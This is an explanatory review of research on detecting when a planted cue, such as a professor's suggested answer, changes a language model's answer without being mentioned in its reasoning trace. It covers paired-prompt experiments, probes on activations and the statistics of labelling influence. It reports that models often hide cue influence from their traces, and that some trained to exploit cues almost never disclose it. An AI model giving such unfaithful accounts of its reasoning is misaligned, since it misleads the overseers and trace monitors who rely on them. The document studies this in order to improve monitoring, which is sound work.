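# Detecting the influence of unstated cues from model internals and resampled reasoning

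## How a cue can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. The people responsible for a model read its traces, or have a second model (a trace monitor) read them, to find out why it answered as it did.

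Reading a model's reasoning trace can show what influenced its answer only if the trace mentions that influence. A cue, which many papers call a hint, is text in the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. A model may switch to B because of the remark, then write a trace that argues for B on the merits without mentioning the professor. To detect the cue's influence, an investigator needs other evidence: how the answers change when the cue is removed, what the network computes internally, and what happens when the model regenerates part of its reasoning.

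Unstated influence can occur without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models sometimes answer Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible-looking trace each time. Planted cues are easier to study because the investigator knows what the cue is and can remove it.

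### The same question with and without the cue

Most studies of planted cues use pairs of prompts. The uncued prompt contains a multiple-choice question and some general instructions, and the cued prompt adds the cue to the same text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, build one cued prompt for every option, so a four-option question has four cued prompts and one uncued prompt. The model answers each prompt separately. Since only the cue differs, the cue causes any systematic difference between the answers.

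The change in answers has to be systematic because models normally pick each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a different trace and answer on every run. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid this variation by always taking the most probable token, which gives one answer per prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, keep the randomness and draw 200 to 500 samples for each prompt. Both comparisons produce a behavioural label, a judgement from the outputs alone of whether the cue mattered.

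Suppose a model answers B to a question in 20 of 100 samples. An investigator adds the sentence "a professor thinks the answer is B", draws another 100 samples, and gets B in 55 of them. The reasoning traces do not mention the professor, but the cue has raised the share of B answers by 35 percentage points. About 20 of the 55 would presumably have been B anyway, and the two counts don't show which ones.

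The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Guo and colleagues used almost the same sentence, "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and also tried attributing the opinion to a friend or a dog. They measured the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. On this scale, the invented model's rise from 20% to 55% is a shift of about 1.6, roughly the same size as a rise from 90% to 98%. In two of the real models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion produced an average shift of at least 2, and the professor's opinion produced a larger one. These are very small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be harder to influence.

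Some traces contain a disclosure, a statement that the model used the cue. For example, one from Qwen 3.5-2B contains the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A passing mention of the cue is not enough. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* that a trace can note a user's preference once, and the answer can follow that preference throughout, without the trace stating a decision to act on it. They count a trace as disclosing the cue only if it states that decision.

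### Activations, probes and AUROC

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values, and after the last layer the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list is about 4,000 numbers long and passes through 30 to 40 layers, so a trace of a thousand tokens produces more than a hundred million activations.

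Nobody can read these numbers directly. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. The investigator picks a layer and a token position, for example the last token before the trace begins, and collects the activations there over many prompts for which the property is known. In the simplest version the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations,

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

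where the h's are the activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until s tends to be high when the property holds and low when it does not. The test is whether the same weights work on questions the probe has not seen. The technique is older than today's models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, date its heyday to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations contained such things as syntactic categories or the length of a sentence.

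The usual score for a probe or other detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are. This is convenient, but it is also a drawback, because if cue influence is rare, most of the cases flagged by a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still be false alarms.

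### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the investigator in the invented case trains a probe on activations from cued prompts and finds that it can identify the option the professor favoured. Probes test whether information about the cue is present inside the model, and we would expect it to be, since the network has processed the professor's sentence as part of the prompt. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the cue changed the answer.

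Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only runs whose traces did not mention the cue, and trained probes to recover the cued option from the activations at the end of the trace. For Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting. Accuracy was lower for Llama-3.1-8B, though still well above chance. It stayed high even when the final answer had not followed the cue. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard review of the method, observes that researchers often take a good score to mean that information is readable or extractable from the activations. Barez and colleagues caution that a model need not use the information a probe can decode.

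To learn whether the cue changed the answer, the investigator has to compare the model's answers with and without it. A single cued run is not enough, because a model that answers B after a cue for B might have answered B anyway. The comparison requires extra samples and knowledge of what the cue was, so researchers also train probes on its results. Such a probe learns from behavioural labels to predict from one cued run whether the cue changed the answer, which is harder than predicting which option was cued. Other methods block or alter the path from the cue's tokens to the answer, or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering), to test whether a particular internal signal carries the cue's influence.

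A cue can change the answer through the written reasoning or bypass it. In the invented case, the professor's remark might lead the model to write arguments that favour B, so that anyone who read them without knowing about the professor would also choose B. A careful reader could then find the bad argument without ever learning about the professor. Alternatively, the remark might lead the model to choose B at the last step, whatever the trace had argued. In that case, checking the arguments may turn up nothing wrong.

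Two families of methods distinguish these possibilities. One swaps traces between cued and uncued prompts to separate the cue's direct effect from its effect through the trace. The other regenerates the trace many times from chosen points to find where the answers begin to favor B. The 2026 edition of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used causal mediation analysis, a method of the first family, and found that cues the trace never mentions can still change the answer through the trace. Such a trace leaves out something important, but it still helps determine the answer rather than justifying one already chosen.

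Disclosure is a separate question from these, since it concerns only what the trace states. Gema and colleagues state that their disclosure measure does not test whether the trace produced the answer. Still, the research began with disclosure, and it remains the most common measurement.

### How often models disclose a cue

The paired design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some features were patterns in the position of the right answer, and others were opinions attributed to an authority. The features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the traces did not mention them.

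In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of cue into questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces tended to be longer when they omitted the cue, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Young also reports Chen and colleagues' finding that disclosure stayed below 2% when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit cues.

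Rates for later models cover a much wider range. Young gave the same six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found disclosure rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on which classifier or model judges the reasoning. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Gema and colleagues' second judge model also gave higher disclosure rates than the first for all 15 models. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, though it also changes slightly with the judge.

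The disclosure rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows cues. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measure the two separately in 11 models, on GPQA questions that each model could usually answer unaided. All 11 followed a simple planted answer more often than chance would explain. The paper's summary measure is the rate of following the cue without disclosing it, minus the rate of picking the same option with no cue. For the invented case this gives 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. The real models ranged from 0.03, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 0.38, for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was only moderately prone to follow the cue, but when it did, it left the cue undisclosed more often than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often and was in the middle of the group on disclosure.

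By July 2026, results for the leading closed models were mixed. Recent Claude models still followed cues, though less often than those of early 2025. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues fairly often and rarely disclosed them. Models generally disclosed wrong cues more readily than right ones, and most tests use mainly wrong cues, so published rates probably somewhat overstate how often models disclose cues. But outsiders can see only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning traces, so a figure like GPT-5.5's may partly reflect what the summary left out.

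The 2025 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that researchers have read too much into a trace's failure to mention a cue. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any account of its computation in a sequence of sentences has to compress and select, and may leave out the cue. The 2026 edition adds evidence that short token limits are partly responsible, with larger budgets raising disclosure to as much as 90% in some settings. This seems a fair objection to treating an omission as proof that the trace is unfaithful. It is less help to anyone who relies on a trace monitor, who needs to know about the cue whatever the reason it was left out.

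A trace can also claim that a cue influenced the answer when it did not. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces of three models with the output of a probe that detects reliance on a cue. When the probe found reliance, the trace disclosed the cue in about 29% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and about 23% for Gemma 2 9B. But in 9.0% of all Qwen3-8B answers, the trace claimed reliance on the cue and the probe found none. In another 10.1%, the probe found reliance that the trace did not disclose. Some of these mismatches must be probe errors, because the probe's accuracy on unseen cases was between 83% and 91% across the paper's tasks. A probe also needs access to activations, which outsiders do not have for closed models. Sampling answers with and without the cue needs only the ability to send prompts, and it provides the labels used to train probes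 of this kind.

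## Establishing that the cue changed the answer

Building or testing a detector of cue influence requires cases where we already know whether the cue changed the answer. Behavioural labels supply these cases, so errors in the labels limit how accurately a test can measure the detector's performance. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will seem to be wrong on a fifth of the cases.

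### Motivated, resistant and aligned responses

Mirtaheri and Belkin sort each cued response by comparing it with the answer to the uncued prompt. Suppose the cue points to B. If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, the response is *motivated*. If it answers A both times, the response is *resistant*. If it answers B both times, the response is *aligned* with the cue, but the model apparently would have chosen B anyway. The few cases where the model switches to an option the cue did not name fall outside these three classes.

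A single cued run is enough to recognise a resistant response, because its answer is not the cued option. Motivated and aligned responses are much harder to tell apart, since both end in the cued option.

The mix of classes depends on the cue and the questions. The most effective of Mirtaheri and Belkin's three cues was an earlier reply, written into the conversation as if the model had already chosen the cued option. The least effective was a metadata tag that marked the cued option as correct. Resistant responses were most common on algebra problems, and motivated responses were much more common on commonsense questions. The experiment cues each option in turn, so only one cued prompt per question can point to the model's original answer, and aligned responses make up at most a quarter of the total on four-option questions.

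A response labeled aligned may still have been influenced by the cue. A model might answer B because of the professor's remark when the remark is present, and reach B by its own reasoning when it is absent. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They argue that comparing answers does not generally yield reliable negative cases, so they do not report how often a trace monitor is right about uninfluenced responses. A detector that flags an aligned response may therefore be right that the model used the cue, even if the answer would have been the same without it.

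### Rules for deciding that a cue mattered

Mirtaheri and Belkin use the rule that needs the least compute. It compares one pair of greedy (most-probable-token) answers and counts a single switch to the cued option as influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same rule but picks the cued option at random from those the model did not choose, so aligned responses cannot arise.

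A greedy pair is repeatable, but it shows only whether the answer changed, not how much the cue shifted the probability of each answer. The greedy answer is usually, though not always, the most common answer under sampling. When it is, a cue that raises B from 45% to 55% of samples can change the greedy answer, while a cue that raises B from 5% to 45% may not, if another option stays ahead.

Sampling many answers avoids this problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer MMLU questions, each 100 times with a cue for a wrong option and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the cue raised the share of cued answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue.

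Some of the 40 could still be there by chance. If the cue has no effect and the chance of the cued answer is 20% in both conditions, the difference between two sets of 100 samples has a standard error of about 5.7 points. That difference will exceed 10 points about 3% of the time, so an investigator who screens hundreds of questions will include a few such questions by mistake.

Bürger and colleagues set a similar threshold, a rise in probability of more than 0.08, because smaller effects are hard to distinguish from sampling error. They also argue that a very small effect, say 0.01, may mean only that the cue tipped a close decision, in which case it seems unfair to require the trace to mention it.

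The loosest rule does not use the uncued prompt. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, count a model as using the cue whenever it chooses the cued option, which in their experiments is always wrong. They acknowledge that a model can choose that option for other reasons, or be susceptible to the cue without choosing the cued option. They defend the rule by reporting that between 76% and 87% of all errors fell on the cued option, whereas about a third of ordinary errors on a four-option question would. This is good evidence that the cues worked, but weaker evidence that the cue changed any particular answer, as the arithmetic below shows.

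### Why a single flip may be noise

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested how reliable single flips are when answers are sampled. They gave maths problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked again, adding a tentative suggestion of the correct answer from the user. They labelled the trace as a flip if the model now gave that answer and the trace did not refer to the suggestion. This produced 185 flips for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

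They then drew fresh samples for the same problems without the cue. In one fresh attempt, Llama solved 59% of the problems on which its answer had flipped. In two fresh attempts, Llama failed both times on only 47 of its 185 problems, and Qwen on only 20 of its 70.

The selection procedure explains much of this. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, with or without the suggestion. It has a 40% chance of failing the uncued attempt and a 60% chance of then passing the cued one, so the problem has a 24% chance of being labeled a flip even though the cue has no effect. Requiring the uncued answer to be wrong selects unlucky attempts as well as hard problems.

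The check does not mean that 59% of the labels are false, because the suggestion may have produced the correct answer in the cued run even if the model could also have found it unaided. The problems also clearly differ in difficulty. If Llama had the same 41% chance of failing each one, it would have failed about 17% of them twice, but it failed 25% twice. Angdembay and colleagues describe the label as a fact about one pair of samples, not as a claim that the model could not solve the problem.

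Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but adding any sentence to a prompt can still change the most probable token early in the trace, after which the reasoning may go another way. The natural control is a placebo cue, a sentence of similar form that favours no option, such as "a professor has read this question". If B rose from 20% to 24% under the placebo and to 55% under the real cue, the professor's opinion would account for 31 points of the 35-point rise.

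None of the labelling rules described here includes a placebo. Angdembay and colleagues' fresh uncued samples come closest, but they measure only the randomness of sampling, not the effect of extra text. The dog's opinion in Guo and colleagues' work is not a placebo either, because it still favours an option.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's data partly substitute for a placebo. If extra text only made the model's answers less stable, a model that first answered A and then saw a cue for B would switch to C or D about twice as often as to B. They report that switches to an uncued option are uncommon, so most of their motivated responses probably reflect the cue's content. A placebo would still be useful for their most effective cue, which adds a turn to the conversation and asks the model to explain an answer it has supposedly given.

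### What answer rates can establish about one trace

In the invented example from the previous section, the model answers B in 20% of samples without the cue and 55% of samples with it. Of the 55 B answers in every 100 cued samples, how many would have been different without the professor's remark?

This is an old question in epidemiology and law, where people ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. They show that frequencies alone, even from a perfect experiment, set limits on this probability but generally cannot determine its exact value.

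The limits follow from counting. If, for example, 55 of 100 cued runs end in B and 20 of the same 100 would have ended in B without the cue, the data don't show how many runs are in both groups. The cue accounts for 35 of the B answers if all 20 runs are among the 55, and for all 55 if none are.

| How the runs line up | B with and without the cue | B only with the cue | B only without the cue | B in neither | Share of the 55 that needed the cue |
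|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 20 | 35 | 0 | 45 | 64% |
| Independent | 11 | 44 | 9 | 36 | 80% |
| No overlap | 0 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 100% |

If p₁ is the cued rate and p₀ the uncued rate, and the cue raises the rate, Tian and Pearl's general result is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

Here the lower limit is (0.55 − 0.20)/0.55, or 64%, and the upper limit is 0.55/0.55, or 100%. The formula assumes that nothing else affects both the presence of the cue and the answer, which holds because the investigator decides which prompts get the cue. Tian and Pearl prove that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without a further assumption. With 10,000 samples instead of 100, the investigator would measure the 20% and the 55% more precisely, but the range would still run from 64% to 100%.

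If we assume that the cue never turns the model away from B, the probability is exactly 64%. Epidemiologists often make the equivalent assumption that an exposure never prevents the disease. The assumption seems less safe for language models, since a model might distrust an unsupported appeal to a professor and avoid an option it would otherwise have chosen.

In the middle row of the table, an investigator pairs each cued B answer with one independent uncued sample and labels the answer as influenced if the two differ. The uncued sample is something other than B 80% of the time, so 80% of the cued B answers get the label. This figure depends only on the uncued rate, so it would still be 80% if the professor's remark had no effect and B came up 20% of the time with or without it.

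Reusing the same random numbers for both runs gives each cued run a definite partner, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. Once the two texts diverge, the same numbers are used to choose between different words. Two sampling programs with identical answer rates can also pair the runs differently. Answer rates therefore don't determine whether the cue influenced a particular sampled trace. Bürger and colleagues reach the same conclusion and make claims only about sets of traces.

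The lower limit is still useful for judging the labelling rules. A rise of 10 points passes Macar and colleagues' threshold, apart from rounding error, wherever it starts. But a rise from 2% to 12% means that the cue was necessary for at least 83% of the cued answers, while for a rise from 80% to 90% the lower limit is only 11%. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often looked for a doubling of the risk, which is where the lower limit reaches 50%. A ratio of this kind would be a better filter than a fixed number of points for labelling individual traces.

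The same calculation weakens Nguyen and colleagues' defence of their rule. Without a cue, their two Gemma models got 28% and 34% of GPQA questions right. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models would have picked the option named by the cue on about 23% of questions. With the cue, they picked it on about 68%. The cue would then have caused at least (0.68 − 0.23)/0.68, or 66%, of those answers, so as many as a third of the answers that count as cue use could be ordinary mistakes. For Llama's 185 flips, where the uncued rate averaged about 59%, the share that can be firmly attributed to the suggestion is at most 41%, however well the suggestion worked.

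The best remedy is to choose questions on which the model almost never gives the cued answer unaided. If the uncued rate is 2% and the cued rate is 55%, at least 96% of the cued answers needed the cue, so labelling all of them as influenced introduces little error. Cueing wrong options on questions the model usually gets right, as Dhoot and colleagues do, helps keep the uncued rate low. But a few uncued samples are not enough to confirm a low rate. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three uncued attempts in a row. After 100 attempts without the cued answer, the investigator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%.

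### Whether the trace discloses the cue

To find *unstated* influence, an investigator must also label each trace by whether it discloses the cue. The simplest method is to search for keywords. Mirtaheri and Belkin discard any trace that contains "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They apply this filter to two of their three cues, but not to the third, which takes the form of an earlier reply and has no obvious name to search for. When they had a language model check a subset of traces, the keywords had caught nearly all the mentions it found.

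Keyword lists need to fit the wording of the cue. When Angdembay and colleagues replaced the user's suggestion with a note about an answer key, they searched again with patterns adapted to the new wording. They found four Llama traces, out of 187, that referred to "the given answer", and removed those four.

Keywords also match traces in which the model mentions the professor only to disagree, or answers a question about an expert. Researchers who want a clean set of undisclosed cases only lose some data to these false matches. They are a bigger problem for researchers measuring how often models disclose cues, because they inflate the rate.

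Model judges are supposed to make this distinction. The judge in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gpt-oss-20b, must quote evidence from the trace and answer "true" only if it is clear from the trace that the cue led to the answer. If the model mentions the professor's suggestion in the trace but claims it made no difference, the judge should answer "false". Nguyen and colleagues' judge applies a looser standard and accepts any mention of the cue, so disclosure rates from the two papers are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check their judge against human labels.

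In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against human labels on 100 traces in which the answer had changed after the cue. The judge agreed with the labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (its recall).

These percentages imply the following counts:

| | Judge: disclosed | Judge: not disclosed |
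|---|---|---|
| Human: disclosed | 5 | 11 |
| Human: not disclosed | 9 | 75 |

Only 16 of the 100 traces disclosed the cue, so a judge that always answered "not disclosed" would have agreed with the humans 84% of the time, more often than the real judge did. The real judge's overall disclosure rate of 14% is still close to the human figure of 16%, because it wrongly labeled almost as many traces "disclosed" as "not disclosed". A judge can therefore estimate a model's average disclosure rate reasonably well but be unreliable on individual traces, which a detector has to learn from.

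A stronger judge, GPT-4o, reached 87% agreement and 80% precision on the same traces. It improved on the weaker judge by raising fewer false alarms, but it missed 12 of the 16 disclosures, one more than the weaker judge did. With either judge, about 87% of the traces marked as undisclosed really were, compared with 84% of the whole sample. Sixteen disclosures are too few to estimate recall precisely (the weaker judge's could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 59%), but neither judge seems to have made the undisclosed set much purer. In response, Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their main tests on traces that contained no words from the cue, and the results barely changed. A strict keyword filter may well be the safer choice for collecting undisclosed cases, perhaps with a judge to catch paraphrases.

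Errors in the two labels also interact. A model that would have answered B anyway is unlikely to mention the professor, so false flips tend to be counted as undisclosed cases. In the invented example, suppose the cue was necessary for 35 of the 55 B answers, and 14 traces disclose it, all among those 35. The true disclosure rate is 14/35, or 40%. An investigator who treats all 55 answers as influenced will report 14/55, or about 25%, and overestimate how often the model fails to disclose the cue's influence.

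Bürger and colleagues' measure corrects for this without labelling individual traces as influenced. They divide the share of cued answers that disclose the cue by the lower limit on the share that the cue influenced, and cap the result at 1. In the example this gives 0.25/0.64, or about 0.4. If the cue influenced more than 35 of the answers, the measure overstates the true disclosure rate.

Even by this lenient standard, they found clear failures on a difficult medical diagnosis task, where a fact about the patient takes the place of the cue. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without writing out its reasoning, and this influence was almost never stated in the traces.

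## Training a probe to detect reliance on the cue

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on behavioural labels for Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, so that a probe could classify a new run from its activations alone.

### What the probe has to predict

A probe can be trained to predict which option the cue named or whether the cue changed the answer. The first target is easier, and the investigator already has its labels from writing the cue. The difficulty of the second depends on when the probe reads the activations. After the trace, the answer identifies resistant responses, so the probe only has to separate motivated responses from aligned ones. Before the trace, there is no answer to check, so the probe has to distinguish resistant responses too.

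| Task | Where the probe reads | What it has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cue recovery | End of the trace, or points along it | Which option the cue named |
| Detection after the trace | Last token of the trace | Motivated or aligned |
| Detection before the trace | Last position before the trace | Motivated, or aligned or resistant |

### Preparing the data

Mirtaheri and Belkin used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, AQuA (algebra word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. They took 800 training and 200 test questions from ARC-Challenge, and 3,200 training and 800 test questions from each of the others. They cued every option in turn, so the MMLU training questions alone gave 12,800 cued runs for each model and cue.

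The cues included the earlier reply, the metadata tag and an expert's suggestion. Each of the 36 combinations of model, question set and cue had its own probes. A probe therefore couldn't score well just by identifying algebra questions, on which models resist cues more often.

All the cued versions of a question have to go in either the training set or the test set. On some questions, a model follows whatever cue it gets. If the runs with cues for A and C on such a question were in the training set and the run with a cue for D was in the test set, a probe could label the test run correctly by recognising the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin drew training and test questions from separate pools and set aside a fifth of the training questions for choosing the probe's settings.

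They applied their keyword filter before training and testing the probes. They did not apply it to the earlier-reply cue, so a third of the results relate only loosely to unstated influence.

The token at which activations are taken affects what a good probe score means. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the written text. A probe that uses them may be detecting what the trace already states. Hong and colleagues take activations even later, at the answer letter. Angdembay and colleagues delete the user's suggestion before computing the activations, so their probe can use only information from the question and the trace.

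Mirtaheri and Belkin tried the first three layers of each model, the last three and ten evenly spaced ones, for a total of up to 16 per model. Detection of motivated responses improved with depth in all three models, and the main comparisons use the last layer. For cue recovery they chose the layer with the best average accuracy, which was layer 20 for Qwen, 28 for Llama and 34 for Gemma.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

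Their main probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which can also learn curved boundaries between classes, unlike the weighted sum described earlier. The RFM labels a new activation vector based on nearby training examples, and it learns from the data which directions should count when measuring closeness.

The idea came from a finding about neural networks. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that the directions a trained layer emphasises closely match the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. Sensitivity can be computed for any predictor, so the paper also used it to improve kernel machines, which predict from similarity to stored examples and ordinarily treat all directions alike. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) applied the resulting method to language-model activations in *Aggregate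 and conquer*.

The similarity between two activation vectors x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L).

The square root is a distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction contributes to it. The bandwidth L controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with M as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. (This is Beaglehole and colleagues' starting point.)
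2. Fit a predictor f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + …, with one term for each training example. The weights α solve (K + λI)α = y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples and y holds their labels. The constant λ keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not simply memorise the labels.
3. At each training example, compute the gradient ∇f, which gives the rate at which the prediction changes as each activation changes.
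4. Replace M with the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are only two activations and the label depends almost entirely on the first. After one fit, the average squared gradient might be 1 for the first activation and 0.01 for the second, with zeros in the off-diagonal entries of M. Two examples that differ by 1 only in the second activation were 1 apart before the update. Under the new M they are √0.01, or 0.1, apart, and with L = 1 their similarity rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Examples that differ by 1 only in the first activation are still 1 apart. The next fit therefore treats examples that differ only in the second activation as more similar, which helps when there are thousands of activations and most are irrelevant.

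Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds of this. For each probe, they tried 18 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best AUROC on the validation questions.

They also trained linear probes on the same activations and labels. The RFM did at least as well in most of the combinations, and its advantage was clearest before the trace. After the trace, it was better for Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe was better for Llama. Beaglehole and colleagues' results for detecting hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B are also mixed. With a single layer, the RFM was more accurate than linear regression on one test (82.0% against 78.6%). On another, it reached 91.6%, slightly below linear regression (92.0%) and logistic regression (92.8%).

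The RFM may have an early advantage because it can compare the cue with the model's own preference, which would make that advantage harder to interpret. Among runs that end in the cued option, a response is motivated if the cue named a different option from the one the model would have chosen unaided. Suppose the activations before the trace encode the cued option in one direction and the model's own preference in another. With two options, the matching cases are A–A and B–B, and the mismatches are A–B and B–A. No straight line separates the two groups, so no weighted sum of the cue and the preference can distinguish them. An RFM can learn the comparison, and would then predict the label quite well even if the model itself had never compared the cue with its own preference.

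### Recovering the cued option

At the end of the trace, the probes recovered the cued option with over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 20% or 25%. Accuracy was also high when the answer did not follow the cue. A probe that only detected the upcoming answer would recover the cue in motivated or aligned responses, where the answer is the cued option, but not in these cases. If the expert says B and the model answers A, the activations at the end of the trace still contain information about B.

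The probe recovers the cue even from resistant responses, in which the cue did not change the answer, so recovering a cue doesn't show that the model relied on it. When producing these responses, the model may even retrieve the expert's suggestion in order to reject it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) made the same point about properties that earlier language models encode but do not need for their task.

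Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes at intermediate points in the trace and showed the result for Qwen on MMLU with the expert's suggestion. At layer 20, probe accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the cued option as it approaches its answer.

The model can still use the cue during the dip, because the expert's sentence remains in the context and the attention layers can retrieve information from it at every later token. A probe that reads the residual stream at one token detects only the information that the model has brought to that token. Halfway through a calculation, the next token may depend on the last few digits and not on the expert's sentence.

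The cue could still matter during the dip. It might act at only a few tokens, such as where the model decides which option to examine first, and a probe at the halfway point would usually miss them. Or it might have affected the opening sentences, with the rest of the argument following from the text without further use of the expert's remark. The cue's influence would then pass through the middle of the trace even though a probe couldn't read the cued option there.

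The curve may also partly reflect how the probes work. At the start of the trace, every run has just reached the end of a similar prompt, and at the end every run is about to give an answer. At the halfway point, one run may be in the middle of an equation and another at the end of a sentence. A single probe has to find one pattern that works across all these tokens, and it could fail even if each token carried some information about the cue. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, which tracks when a model has settled on an answer, uses attention probes that pool information from earlier tokens. A pooled probe might well remove the dip here, but if it had access to the prompt's tokens, it might simply detect the cue in the prompt.

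The rise at the end is easier to accept, though it is not specific to cues. *Why2Speak* probed for the model's decision at four points in the trace. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. A classifier that used only text scored 0.631, about the same as the earlier probes. Information about the options may generally become easier to decode when a model is about to choose one.

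### Predicting influence before the trace

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes separated motivated responses from all others before the model had written any reasoning, with average AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. The paper shows the individual averages only in a plot. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, a workshop paper on Qwen2.5-7B and MMLU, also found that non-linear probes could predict early in the trace whether the model would follow a cue.

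Mirtaheri and Belkin propose using early probes as a gate, to stop runs that would use computation to rationalise the cued answer. The probes' AUROCs are modest for that purpose. If the scores for motivated responses and for other responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.82 that catches 80% of motivated responses will also flag about a third of the others. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 that catches the same share will flag about 60% of the others. A gate this inaccurate could prompt a second run without the cue, but it shouldn't block answers.

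It is unsurprising that a model's answer can be predicted to some extent before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts a model's final yes-or-no answer from the last token before the reasoning. Its probe takes the difference between the average activations for runs that end in yes and those that end in no, then scores new runs by how closely their activations align with that direction. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report AUROCs above 0.9 on most tasks for linear probes at the same position. But a probe that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily detect reliance on the cue, since a model can settle on B early either because of the expert or because it already knows the answer.

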